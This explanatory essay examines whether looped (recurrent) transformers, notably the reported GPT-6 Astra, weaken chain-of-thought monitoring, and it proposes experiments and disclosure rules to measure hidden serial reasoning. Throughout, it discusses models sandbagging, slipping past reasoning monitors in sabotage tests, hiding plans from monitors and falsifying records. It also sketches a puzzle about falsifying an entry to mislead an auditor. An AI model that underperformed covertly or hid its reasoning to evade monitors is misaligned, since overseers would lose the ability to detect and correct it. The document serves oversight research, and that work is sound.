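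An intention may not correspond to any one token. If a sandbagging model finds the right answer and then picks a wrong one, a readout might show "B" in an early loop and "C" in a later one. Huginn produces the same pattern when it honestly revises an answer. A developer with an answer key could notice that the sandbagging model keeps moving from right answers to wrong ones, which would be suspicious, but ordinary work usually has no answer key. A word like "test" in the hidden states is weak evidence of sandbagging, since an honest model also recognises tests.

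Engels and colleagues suggest training DiffusionGemma to reason strategically while it revises a block and to keep that reasoning out of the finished text. Researchers would then know what reasoning was hidden and could test whether their methods detect it.

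## GPT-6 Astra and whether developers will add more recurrence

The looped models that researchers have been able to study have at most 20 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model it was about to release.

### What was reported and what OpenAI confirmed

*Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes parts of The Information's story. A person with knowledge of Astra's development told the site that a new technique had improved the model but would also make it and similar models reveal less of their thinking. The site called the technique "recurrent depth", another name for looping. It said the reduced visibility was not necessarily a significant issue with Astra itself, but that people at OpenAI and elsewhere worried about developers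 taking the technique further. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the story also described OpenAI's approach as similar to Huginn's and said the company was limiting its use of the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler says the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed Korbak and colleagues' position paper on preserving readable reasoning a year earlier.

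About four hours after the story appeared, Pachocki replied that the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. He wanted to stop confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse, for reasons that did not depend on architecture.

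OpenAI has therefore put a rough limit on Astra's depth, but it has not published a layer count or a loop count.

| Claim about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| It loops some of its layers | The Information's report. Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers described the looping as limited |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement |
| It has about 180 layers, counting repeats, to GPT-4's 120 | Numbers that Astral Codex Ten made up for illustration |
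| It runs two to four loops | A guess by Astral Codex Ten |
| It runs three or four loops | A guess in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* |

Astral Codex Ten explains Pachocki's claim with a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times. A token passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the model is as deep as an ordinary eight-layer model. If GPT-4 did have 120 layers, Astra would have at most 240. With the width and context length of the 60-layer model in the earlier example, Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives a 240-layer model a depth of 20,640. That is a little deeper than any open model they found and well within what they expected of closed models.

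The guesses about loop count depend on the assumption that Astra repeats most of its layers. A stack of 60 layers would reach 240 in four loops, and a stack of 80 would in three. But a model can also repeat a small block many times, as Huginn does, and that design would also fit Pachocki's statement.

Pachocki also did not specify whether the figure covers a single token or a whole answer. If Astra's loops share attention records, a limit on loops per token might not limit the hidden depth of a whole answer, as *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* warns.

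### What the system card added

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes Astra's CoT as substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models.

Part of the change is that Astra can do much more without writing anything down. AISI tested it on competition maths with no written reasoning and estimated a time horizon of about half an hour, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. If the time horizon had kept doubling every nine months, an increase that large would have taken more than two years. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate the estimate.

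In tests where nobody asked it to hide anything, Astra also wrote shorter chains of thought than Sol, and they more often lacked the evidence a monitor needed. This difference in evidence mostly disappeared when the two models wrote reasoning of similar length, but not on every test. Astra was also much better at following instructions about what its reasoning should look like, which OpenAI calls controllability. A model that can shape its reasoning text on request might also be able to shape it to mislead a monitor.

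OpenAI then told Astra to misbehave without being noticed. In sabotage tests, Astra sometimes got past monitors that read only its reasoning, but a specialised monitor that also saw its actions caught nearly every attempt. Sandbagging was harder to detect. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch the model if the model tried to underperform covertly. This conclusion fits the earlier estimate that sandbagging on a familiar test needs very few hidden steps.

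Astra's long reasoning still showed up in its text. OpenAI gave Astra a programming job and asked it to secretly solve maths problems at the same time, choosing problems that take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor that was looking for unrelated maths, and could see both Astra's reasoning and its actions, detected it every time. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to harmful tasks that a model can complete without a chain of thought.

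This is direct evidence that Astra's hidden steps, however many there are, cannot replace thousands of tokens of written work. Mowshowitz doubts the result extends to scheming in general. Maths is unusually hard to do without writing it down, and the monitor knew what kind of secret task to look for. A schemer might also write down only the innocent parts of its plan, like the burglar in the earlier example.

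The evasion results mostly come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade, so they show what Astra can do but are little evidence of what it tends to do. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions, which the company cites as its reason for releasing the model. AISI found that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not directly test whether it succeeds.

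### Whether intelligence or depth caused the fall

Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the position paper and then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence. Korbak did not think that architectural changes were responsible, or that OpenAI had trained the chain of thought directly.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three causes, none of which is recurrence. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions in training, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

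The system card contains one piece of evidence for this view. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. A model's architecture normally stays the same throughout that stage, so the rise must have come from the training. But depth could still have contributed, because reinforcement learning may have taught Astra to use loops it had from the start.

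In the card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not account for the change in *controllability*, but that statement does not cover no-CoT ability, meaning what a model can work out before it writes a token. Extra depth should affect that ability most directly. OpenAI found that the two rose together and is still investigating why.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a study of open models in which the no-CoT time horizon doubled with each 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. At that rate, a model with twice as many layers would have a time horizon about six times as long. AISI's estimate for Astra is between eight and nine times its estimate for Sol. As a rough estimate, then, depth could in principle explain most of the increase if Astra were twice as deep as Sol.

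Depth probably explains much less of the increase. The post's author, who worked on the study, has limited confidence in the figure of 1.3 because the experiments had several confounders. Deeper models usually have more parameters too, but a loop adds none, so looping should help less than adding the same number of new layers. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol. If Sol was already as deep as Astra, depth explains none of the increase.

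Mowshowitz argues that the drop in monitorability is too large for capability gains alone to explain. Based on Astra's general ability, Mowshowitz would have expected a no-CoT horizon of five to nine minutes. Nobody seems to have predicted such a large drop, and OpenAI's March study found that reinforcement learning makes models *less* able to control their reasoning text. These are reasons to look for another cause, but they aren't evidence for looping in particular. Mowshowitz also suggests that OpenAI may have accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought, or that Astra's training data may have included many descriptions of AI companies monitoring their models.

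Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, warns that opaque recurrence could rapidly make chains of thought much harder to monitor. It asks companies to publish evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training method. One suggestion is to compare a change's effect on no-CoT performance with its effect on overall performance. If no-CoT performance improves far more than expected from past models, the change has probably made hidden reasoning in particular easier.

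Astra's no-CoT performance seems to have risen disproportionately. This is consistent with depth having been a significant factor, but equally consistent with a change in training, which can improve unwritten reasoning without adding depth.

One release isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because Astra differs from Sol in many ways. To isolate the effect of looping, OpenAI would have to compare a looped model with an unlooped one trained the same way on the same data. It may have done this internally, but it doesn't describe such a comparison when it discusses the causes. The card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, doesn't settle the question either, because the monitoring test it reports, described at the beginning, may show only a blind spot in the monitor, which could exist at any depth.

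Even a controlled comparison might not show which explanation is right, because the two overlap. If loops let a model solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, the model is more intelligent because it is deeper. Raschka makes a related point in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*: if extra passes let a model write fewer intermediate steps, more of its computation becomes unreadable, but a developer would get the same effect by building a larger model.

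OpenAI could remove the loops if looping caused the problem. But if greater intelligence caused it, as OpenAI says, every developer will face the same problem as its models improve, whatever their architecture. Mowshowitz therefore regards OpenAI's explanation as the worst case and hopes the company is wrong.

### Whether the loop count can simply be turned up

Greenblatt welcomed Pachocki's figure but pointed out that it would also be true of a model with a depth "dial" that OpenAI had set low. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could easily deploy Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether Astra's design made it attractive to scale up depth in the next model. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, also worried that if OpenAI pushed the technique further, it could massively increase the recurrence, which Shlegeris thinks would destroy chain-of-thought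 monitoring.

An ordinary transformer has no such dial. To make one deeper, a developer has to train a new model, and the extra layers slow down all of that training. With a looped transformer, the developer can do most of the training cheaply at a low loop count and try to raise the count at the end. For this reason, the author of *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* expects that if anyone builds a model with a hidden depth of 10,000 operations, it will be a looped one. (The post counts only large operations, as Roger does, so this would be about 25 times GPT-3's depth.)

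Results from published models suggest that developers cannot keep improving a model just by running more loops. Past a certain count, extra loops added almost nothing in Huginn and made Ouro much worse. OpenAI has not disclosed the range of loop counts it used to train Astra, so outsiders cannot tell which of the two it resembles.

The other constraint is computation. The same post cites research in which accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of depth, so each doubling of the loop count gave about the same improvement but took about twice the computation. Going from four loops to 32 would then yield three such improvements and require eight times the computation per token.

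Astral Codex Ten describes recurrence as a tradeoff between better tokens and more tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a model that thinks longer before each token can write fewer of them. If extra loops make each token take five times as much compute, they save compute only when the model can reach the same answer in fewer than a fifth as many tokens. The blog infers that OpenAI found the best balance at two to four loops. The same reasoning shows why loops that take little compute would be bad for monitoring, since a developer benefits from them exactly when they shorten the text.

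No published study has tested high loop counts in a model of Astra's size. The post on Astra's architecture suggests that recurrence becomes more practical as developers spend a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning. During that training, a model already has to generate its answers one token at a time, so recurrence loses less of the parallel processing that makes pretraining fast.

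Estimates of how much more depth would be dangerous are also guesses. The post's author doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough for a model to devise a robust way to falsify the record of its own actions, but thinks ten or twenty times might be. If Astra is already at twice GPT-4's depth, it would need five to ten times as many layers per token to reach that range. Joey Yudelson, another researcher, made a rough estimate from no-CoT time horizons that a model needs six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. Both estimates suggest that one more loop would have little effect compared with the large effect of several more doublings. Neither accounts for what a model could gain from training at the same depth.

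### What might hold developers back

Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending its technique. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news report, relays The Information's claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but considered a slide towards large loop counts a serious risk.

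Some people at OpenAI publicly opposed such a slide. Korbak hoped that frontier companies would jointly commit never to train a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at frontier scale, though Korbak did not think Astra fit that description. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, expects monitoring to become a bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon, because misaligned models can do more harm as they become more capable. In the system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit", which it does not specify, unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

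Others at the company think the chain of thought is the wrong thing to protect. Joshua Achiam called it too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop and argued that keeping it legible should not become a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that the eventual failure of a useful tool is no reason to break it before a replacement exists. Pachocki's position is closer to Shavit's, but it also allows for other methods. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Pachocki told journalists OpenAI would have to strengthen its monitoring, either by extending it to the model's internal activity or by getting models to write down more of their reasoning.

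Voluntary restraint will be hardest to maintain if deeper loops work well. Mowshowitz doubts that depth would then stay low for long, because a company that adds loops gets a better model while everyone shares the loss of oversight. He favours explicit commitments between companies now, and legal rules if those fail.

Experts disagreed about this before the news about Astra. AISI interviewed 25 people from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report published in May. One disagreement it records is whether latent reasoning architectures will replace reasoning in text. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, notes that if they do, one of the strongest current sources of oversight disappears.

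Taylor and colleagues say in the report that developers could lose the readable reasoning of today's models as they scale up training or adopt new designs. Latent reasoning is one of more than twenty ways they identify in which oversight could get worse. They expect oversight to weaken unless developers intervene, though they are less confident about any single route. They also judge that methods for reading a model's internal states are not yet mature enough to make up for the loss.

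## Experiments that would settle the question

Unlike the comparison between Astra and Sol, a good experiment would change one thing at a time and count how many dependent steps a model can take before it writes anything. Researchers would therefore need tasks with a known number of steps.

### Tasks that leave no way around the steps

The toy experiments behind the figure of three layers per serial step used a task meant to work this way. A model received a string of words such as "two", "double" and "one". Its visible job was to write down a running count of the letters in the words, modulo 5. Its hidden job was to follow the words as instructions, adding 2 at "two" and multiplying by 2 at "double", also modulo 5, and to write down only the final result. Training began with one-word strings and added a word each time the model succeeded, so a model's score was roughly the longest string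 it had solved.

A four-layer transformer solved longer strings than a four-layer Mamba, although the experimenter had expected the opposite because Mamba carries a state from token to token. Mamba updates each number in that state separately. Suppose the state has one number for each of five possible values, and the current value is 2. To double it, the model has to switch off the number for 2 and switch on the number for 4, but the update to the number for 4 can't depend on the number for 2. When the experimenter changed Mamba so that the numbers could affect one another's updates, it could do the hidden task.

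A commenter objected that a network might solve a long string once by luck, and asked for the accuracy at each length. The experimenter graphed this for one architecture after 350,000 training examples, and accuracy was near 100% except at a few of the longest lengths. That answers the objection for one model, but the comparison between architectures still depends on the longest string each one solved. A stronger experiment would report each architecture's accuracy at every length, over several training runs.

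The hidden task also has a shortcut, because neighbouring steps can be merged, as in the arithmetic CODI was trained on. For example, adding 2 and then doubling is the same as doubling and then adding 4. The task therefore takes fewer serial steps than the length of the string suggests.

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) uses three tasks that differ in how easily a model can avoid working step by step. The tasks are counting around a cycle of 60 positions, tracking shuffles of four objects, and tracking shuffles of five. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can handle the first two, but probably not the third, which is the cup puzzle. The order of the moves matters with four objects as well as with five, so order alone can't explain why a model fails only with five. The model also has to give the right arrangement after every shuffle, which stops it from learning only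 the final answer.

A model can merge even shuffles of five objects in pairs. To prevent this, one version of the experiment reveals one new shuffle at each loop, since a model can't merge shuffles it hasn't seen.

Another option is Rule 110, which *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) used as a test. It starts with a row of 0s and 1s. In each round, every cell is updated based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The model has to predict the first cell after t rounds. Nobody knows an efficient parallel shortcut for the general problem. The row stays the same length as t rises, so harder problems don't require more memory. A four-layer model got rapidly worse as t rose. Letting a model make several passes over the text before answering helped most on the problems that needed the deepest reasoning. The rows had only 24 cells, which allows about 17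 million patterns, so tests of large models should use rows too long for them to memorise the patterns.

### Looped and ordinary models at matched cost

Researchers can use a suitable task to test whether looping adds anything that the same number of ordinary layers would not. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that loops a four-layer block eight times with one that has 32 distinct layers. Each model read a shuffled list of links that formed a ring of 16 points and had to name the point a given number of hops from a starting point. This table shows how many of five training runs solved the task at every distance up to 15 hops. The learning rate sets how far training adjusts the weights at each step.

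| Learning rate | 4 layers, looped 8 times | 32 distinct layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The middle row suggests that looping made the ability easier to learn, but that depth alone can also provide it. Anyone who had tried only the highest learning rate would have concluded that depth alone doesn't, so a fair test has to tune each design separately. The two designs here also started from different kinds of initial weights.

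The ring also allowed a shortcut. Nine hops forward on a ring of 16 is the same as seven hops back, so no question needed more than eight steps. On a ring of 32, the looped model solved chains of six, zero and one hops in three runs, and the ordinary model never got past one. That favours looping, but one good run out of three is weak evidence.

Researchers can't usually match data, compute and parameters all at once. A block of 15 layers that runs four times costs about as much per token as 60 distinct layers, but has a quarter of the parameters. Fifteen layers that run once have the right number of parameters, but use a quarter of the compute. The test needs both comparisons. (Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because their designers can change parameters and compute separately, as the SMELT study did.)

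The two comparisons together would distinguish three possibilities. If the looped model can't follow longer hidden chains than the 15-layer model, its loops only refine guesses. If it does about as well as the 60-layer model, looping is a way to store a deep model with fewer weights, and a limit on depth would cover it. The most worrying result would be a looped model that beats the 60-layer model on hidden chains but does no better overall, because a depth figure would then understate how much reasoning it can hide.

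Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) did some of the groundwork in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* They trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops, keeping the total number of layers each token passed through at 20. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. Repeating layers therefore improved prediction less than adding new ones. However, the study measured prediction of ordinary text, which rarely requires a chain of inferences. Model size may also matter. In the small study by Ouro's developers, Zhu and colleagues, the advantage of distinct layers grew with the number of loops but shrank as the models got larger.

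A matched test should also record when intermediate results appear, because two models with the same accuracy may not be equally easy to monitor. In Sesodia's looped model, a probe could find the points along a four-hop route one after another, a few layers apart. In the ordinary model that solved the task, probes found nothing past the starting point in the first 25 layers, then found all the remaining points between layers 26 and 30.

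### One model at several loop counts

Running a looped model for more loops gives a cleaner comparison than testing two separate models, because the weights stay the same. If researchers forbid written reasoning and plot accuracy against the number of loops, any change in accuracy comes from the loops.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues did this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), using a small model that had memorised facts about 200 invented entities. The model had to give immediate answers to questions like "Who is Ana's boss's landlord's sister?", a chain of three hops. A version trained with six loops learned chains of 13 hops, and a version trained with eight learned 16. When the researchers ran the finished models for more loops than in training, they reached 17 and 24 hops. Part of the gap between the two arose because the eight-loop model had been trained on longer chains. When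 both were trained on chains of at most 12 hops, they reached 14 and 19.

The extra loops helped only models that had trained with more than four loops, and too many made the answers worse. Still, this is clear evidence that loops can lengthen a hidden chain of reasoning. The remaining question is whether they do so in a large model trained on ordinary text.

The shape of the graph matters more than the average score. The percentages below are invented results for two hypothetical models answering questions with ten possible answers, so guessing scores 10%. Both models have the same results at one loop.

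| Invented results | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, 1 loop | 70 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 28.3 |
| Shifting cutoff, 4 loops | 71 | 69 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 38.3 |
| Shifting cutoff, 16 loops | 72 | 70 | 68 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 48.3 |
| Uniform gain, 4 loops | 80 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 38.3 |
| Uniform gain, 16 loops | 90 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 48.3 |

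The two models' averages are identical, but the first model's longest reliable chain grows from four steps to eight and then to 16, so its loops are doing reasoning it would otherwise have to write down. That makes it a much greater concern for monitoring than the second model, which never gets reliable beyond four steps. The second model's score rises as much on 64-step problems as on two-step ones, which extra reasoning steps can't explain. Perhaps it has learned to rule out unlikely answers, since a model that narrows ten options to about three scores about 30% by guessing.

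How fast the cutoff rises with the number of loops is just as important. In the invented figures, quadrupling the loops only doubles the cutoff, so a chain of 1,024 steps would need 65,536 loops, which no developer would pay for. If the cutoff grew in proportion to the loops, 256 loops would be enough.

A flat graph would be harder to interpret. As *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) points out, ordinary training gives no direct feedback on hidden steps, so a model may never have learned to use the extra loops. Before concluding that extra loops don't help, researchers should train the model on similar problems, retest it, and check that the hidden state hasn't already settled at a fixed point. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that this is common. A rising graph also needs a control, because models trained to loop do badly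 when stopped early, as Huginn did. The comparison should therefore include models trained for each loop count.

### Changing a step partway through

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model took the intermediate steps. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026), 14.5% of correct answers followed written reasoning that contained an error. Researchers have even less to check when the reasoning is hidden, and a probe can detect intermediate results that the model isn't using. They can test whether the model relies on an intermediate result by changing that result and observing the effect.

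*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) treats the key test of an intervention as whether it produces the matching alternative computation, rather than just damaging the model. Suppose a model is working out who "Ana's boss's landlord's sister" is and has got as far as Ana's boss, Ben. Researchers replace the part of the hidden state that represents Ben with the part that represents Bo, taken from a question about someone else's boss. If the model is following the chain, it should go on to find Bo's landlord and then that landlord's sister.

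Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, ran such a test on one of Kohli's models, with ten-hop chains and six loops. When they made the swap at the start of loops two to five, the model gave the answer to the altered chain in 79–97% of cases. In one control, changes of the same size in random directions produced that answer 68 to 82 percentage points less often. In the other, the replacement represented the same entity, reached by a different route, and the model kept its original answer more than 99.5% of the time. At the first loop, though, random changes produced the altered answer in about half of cases, so a swap there provides little evidence.

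The change also spread along the chain in order. When the researchers made the swap at loops two to four, the next two entities in the chain had usually changed one loop later, the third had changed in 31–71% of cases, and the fourth had hardly ever changed. One loop, which is a single pass through four layers, was therefore enough for two or three hops, so neither the number of loops nor the number of layers equals the number of reasoning steps.

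This is the best evidence so far that a looped model can run a long hidden chain of reasoning and depend on every link. But the model was small and trained only on invented facts. In Sesodia's experiments, a similar swap worked when both prompts had the same links, but when the links differed, it gave the expected result in only one of five training runs.

The same method applies to continuous thoughts. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* describes replacing one of the thoughts in a model such as Coconut or CODI and letting the change carry through to the later ones. If nothing else changes, the model may not have needed that thought. I would expect this in CODI, since Liang and Pan found only the last one or two intermediate results there on longer problems.

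Ordinary models also plan a little, and researchers can test that planning in the same way. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studies rhyming couplets, where a model may settle on a rhyme before it starts the second line. Replacing the hidden state at the line break could redirect the rhyme in Gemma 3 27B, but had little effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B. A result from one model therefore may not hold for another, even when the plan is only one word long.

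### Reasoning about other people's beliefs

All the step-counting tasks have exact rules and one right answer. Skill at following links may not carry over to scheming, which requires working out what other people believe, what they want and how they will react. Models might do better at strategy than their arithmetic suggests, because they have read many stories about lies and rivalries and could recall a familiar pattern. They might also do worse, because people can react in many ways and a plan has to allow for several of them. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), which introduced the hop-following task that Sesodia adapted, uses a separate task to measure this kind of breadth.

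A test could start with a puzzle in which an auditor checks whichever account the manager thinks has lost the most money. The manager believes the clerk's report, which leaves out any account the clerk runs herself. Given the real losses, the model has to say which account the auditor will check. To do this, it must work out the report, then the manager's belief, then the auditor's choice. Adding people to the chain of reports adds steps.

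Each person's distortion has to depend on what the previous person reported. For example, if one clerk always leaves out her accounts and the next always leaves out his, the model can remove both sets at once. But if the second clerk leaves out whatever was at the top of the first clerk's list, the model has to work out the first list before the second. A harder version would ask which entry somebody should falsify to send the auditor elsewhere without the clerk noticing. To answer, the model has to try a plan, find the flaw and revise it.

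The most useful control replaces the people in the puzzle with equipment but keeps the rules and the answer the same. The auditor becomes a pump, the manager a gauge and the clerk a faulty sensor. A second control gives some of the people unusual motives, such as a clerk who hopes to get caught, so that relying on a familiar story leads to the wrong answer.

If a model can handle equally long chains of reasoning about people and about pumps, researchers can use synthetic tasks to estimate its hidden strategic reasoning. If reasoning about people is much harder for the model, arithmetic results overstate the danger. If looping lets the model handle longer chains about pumps but not about people, recurrence matters less for scheming than its effect on mathematics suggests.

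Redwood Research describes a test that is closer to real sabotage. A model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tries to complete the side task without a monitor catching it. The testers might tell it to avoid the monitor, search for the most effective prompt, or train it to succeed covertly. Running this test at several loop counts, with side tasks that need different amounts of planning, would connect the cutoff in the invented table to a model's ability to do harm undetected. If deeper loops mostly helped with the side tasks that need long plans, that would be strong evidence for the worry about recurrence.

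### What companies would have to disclose

Only a developer can run most of these tests on a frontier model. Outsiders don't know which models loop, and they lack the access to model internals needed to change the loop count or edit a hidden state. Comparing a looped model with an otherwise identical one without loops would also require another expensive training run.

Redwood proposes that companies report the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. This includes unreleased prototypes, because a company can abandon a risky design more easily at the prototype stage. An outside evaluator would check the figures, but wouldn't necessarily need to see the architecture. Interviews with employees might be enough, if employees could also report false figures to the evaluator.

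A looped model requires two measures of depth. Redwood Research considers the greatest depth a company uses in practice the most important, but says the greatest depth at which the model still works well would also be informative. Knowing the second would settle Greenblatt's question about whether OpenAI could increase Astra's depth.

Measuring a model's depth doesn't show what the model has learned to do with it, so companies would also share their evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training. Independent experts would see the unredacted results, run their own tests and publish their findings, perhaps every six months. Each company would also publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Ideally, it would also say roughly how much of its research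 goes into the risky architectures.

Companies would give away some trade secrets. Redwood accepts this in exchange for public oversight and would allow redactions. If a company reported a high depth figure for a strong model, rivals would learn that looping works, which could encourage the race Pachocki hoped to prevent. The stress tests are also risky because they produce a model that is good at getting past monitors, and the company has to keep it secure.

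Disclosing depth would also miss some of the ways AI agents could communicate. By sharing parts of their attention records, agents could exchange information nobody can read while adding little depth, so Redwood also wants companies to describe how their agents exchange information.

### Ability and willingness

All of these tests would come out badly if a frontier model's cutoff rose in proportion to its loops, its later steps followed every edit to the earlier ones, and it planned around other people's beliefs without writing anything. Those results would establish that the model could work out a deception in its hidden states, but not that it ever would. It might use these abilities only to answer questions faster.

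A bad score is more informative, because a model that can't plan without writing can't scheme without writing, whatever its goals. But this holds only if the model tried. A schemer might fail on purpose, so Redwood thinks stress tests should include some training on the task.

To learn about willingness, researchers have to look at what models do when nobody has told them to misbehave. Redwood suggests collecting real cases of misbehaviour and checking how much of the decision and planning appears in the chain of thought, especially the largest step the model left out. Such cases can prove that a model is willing to do harm without writing down why, but they can't prove that a model is unwilling, because the collection contains only the cases somebody noticed.

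Researchers can also build models with a known hidden fault and see whether auditors find it and explain the motive behind it. This measures the auditors' skill but shows little about which faults ordinary training produces, because the researchers put the fault there themselves. An honest model and a patient schemer with the same abilities could score the same on all of these capability tests.
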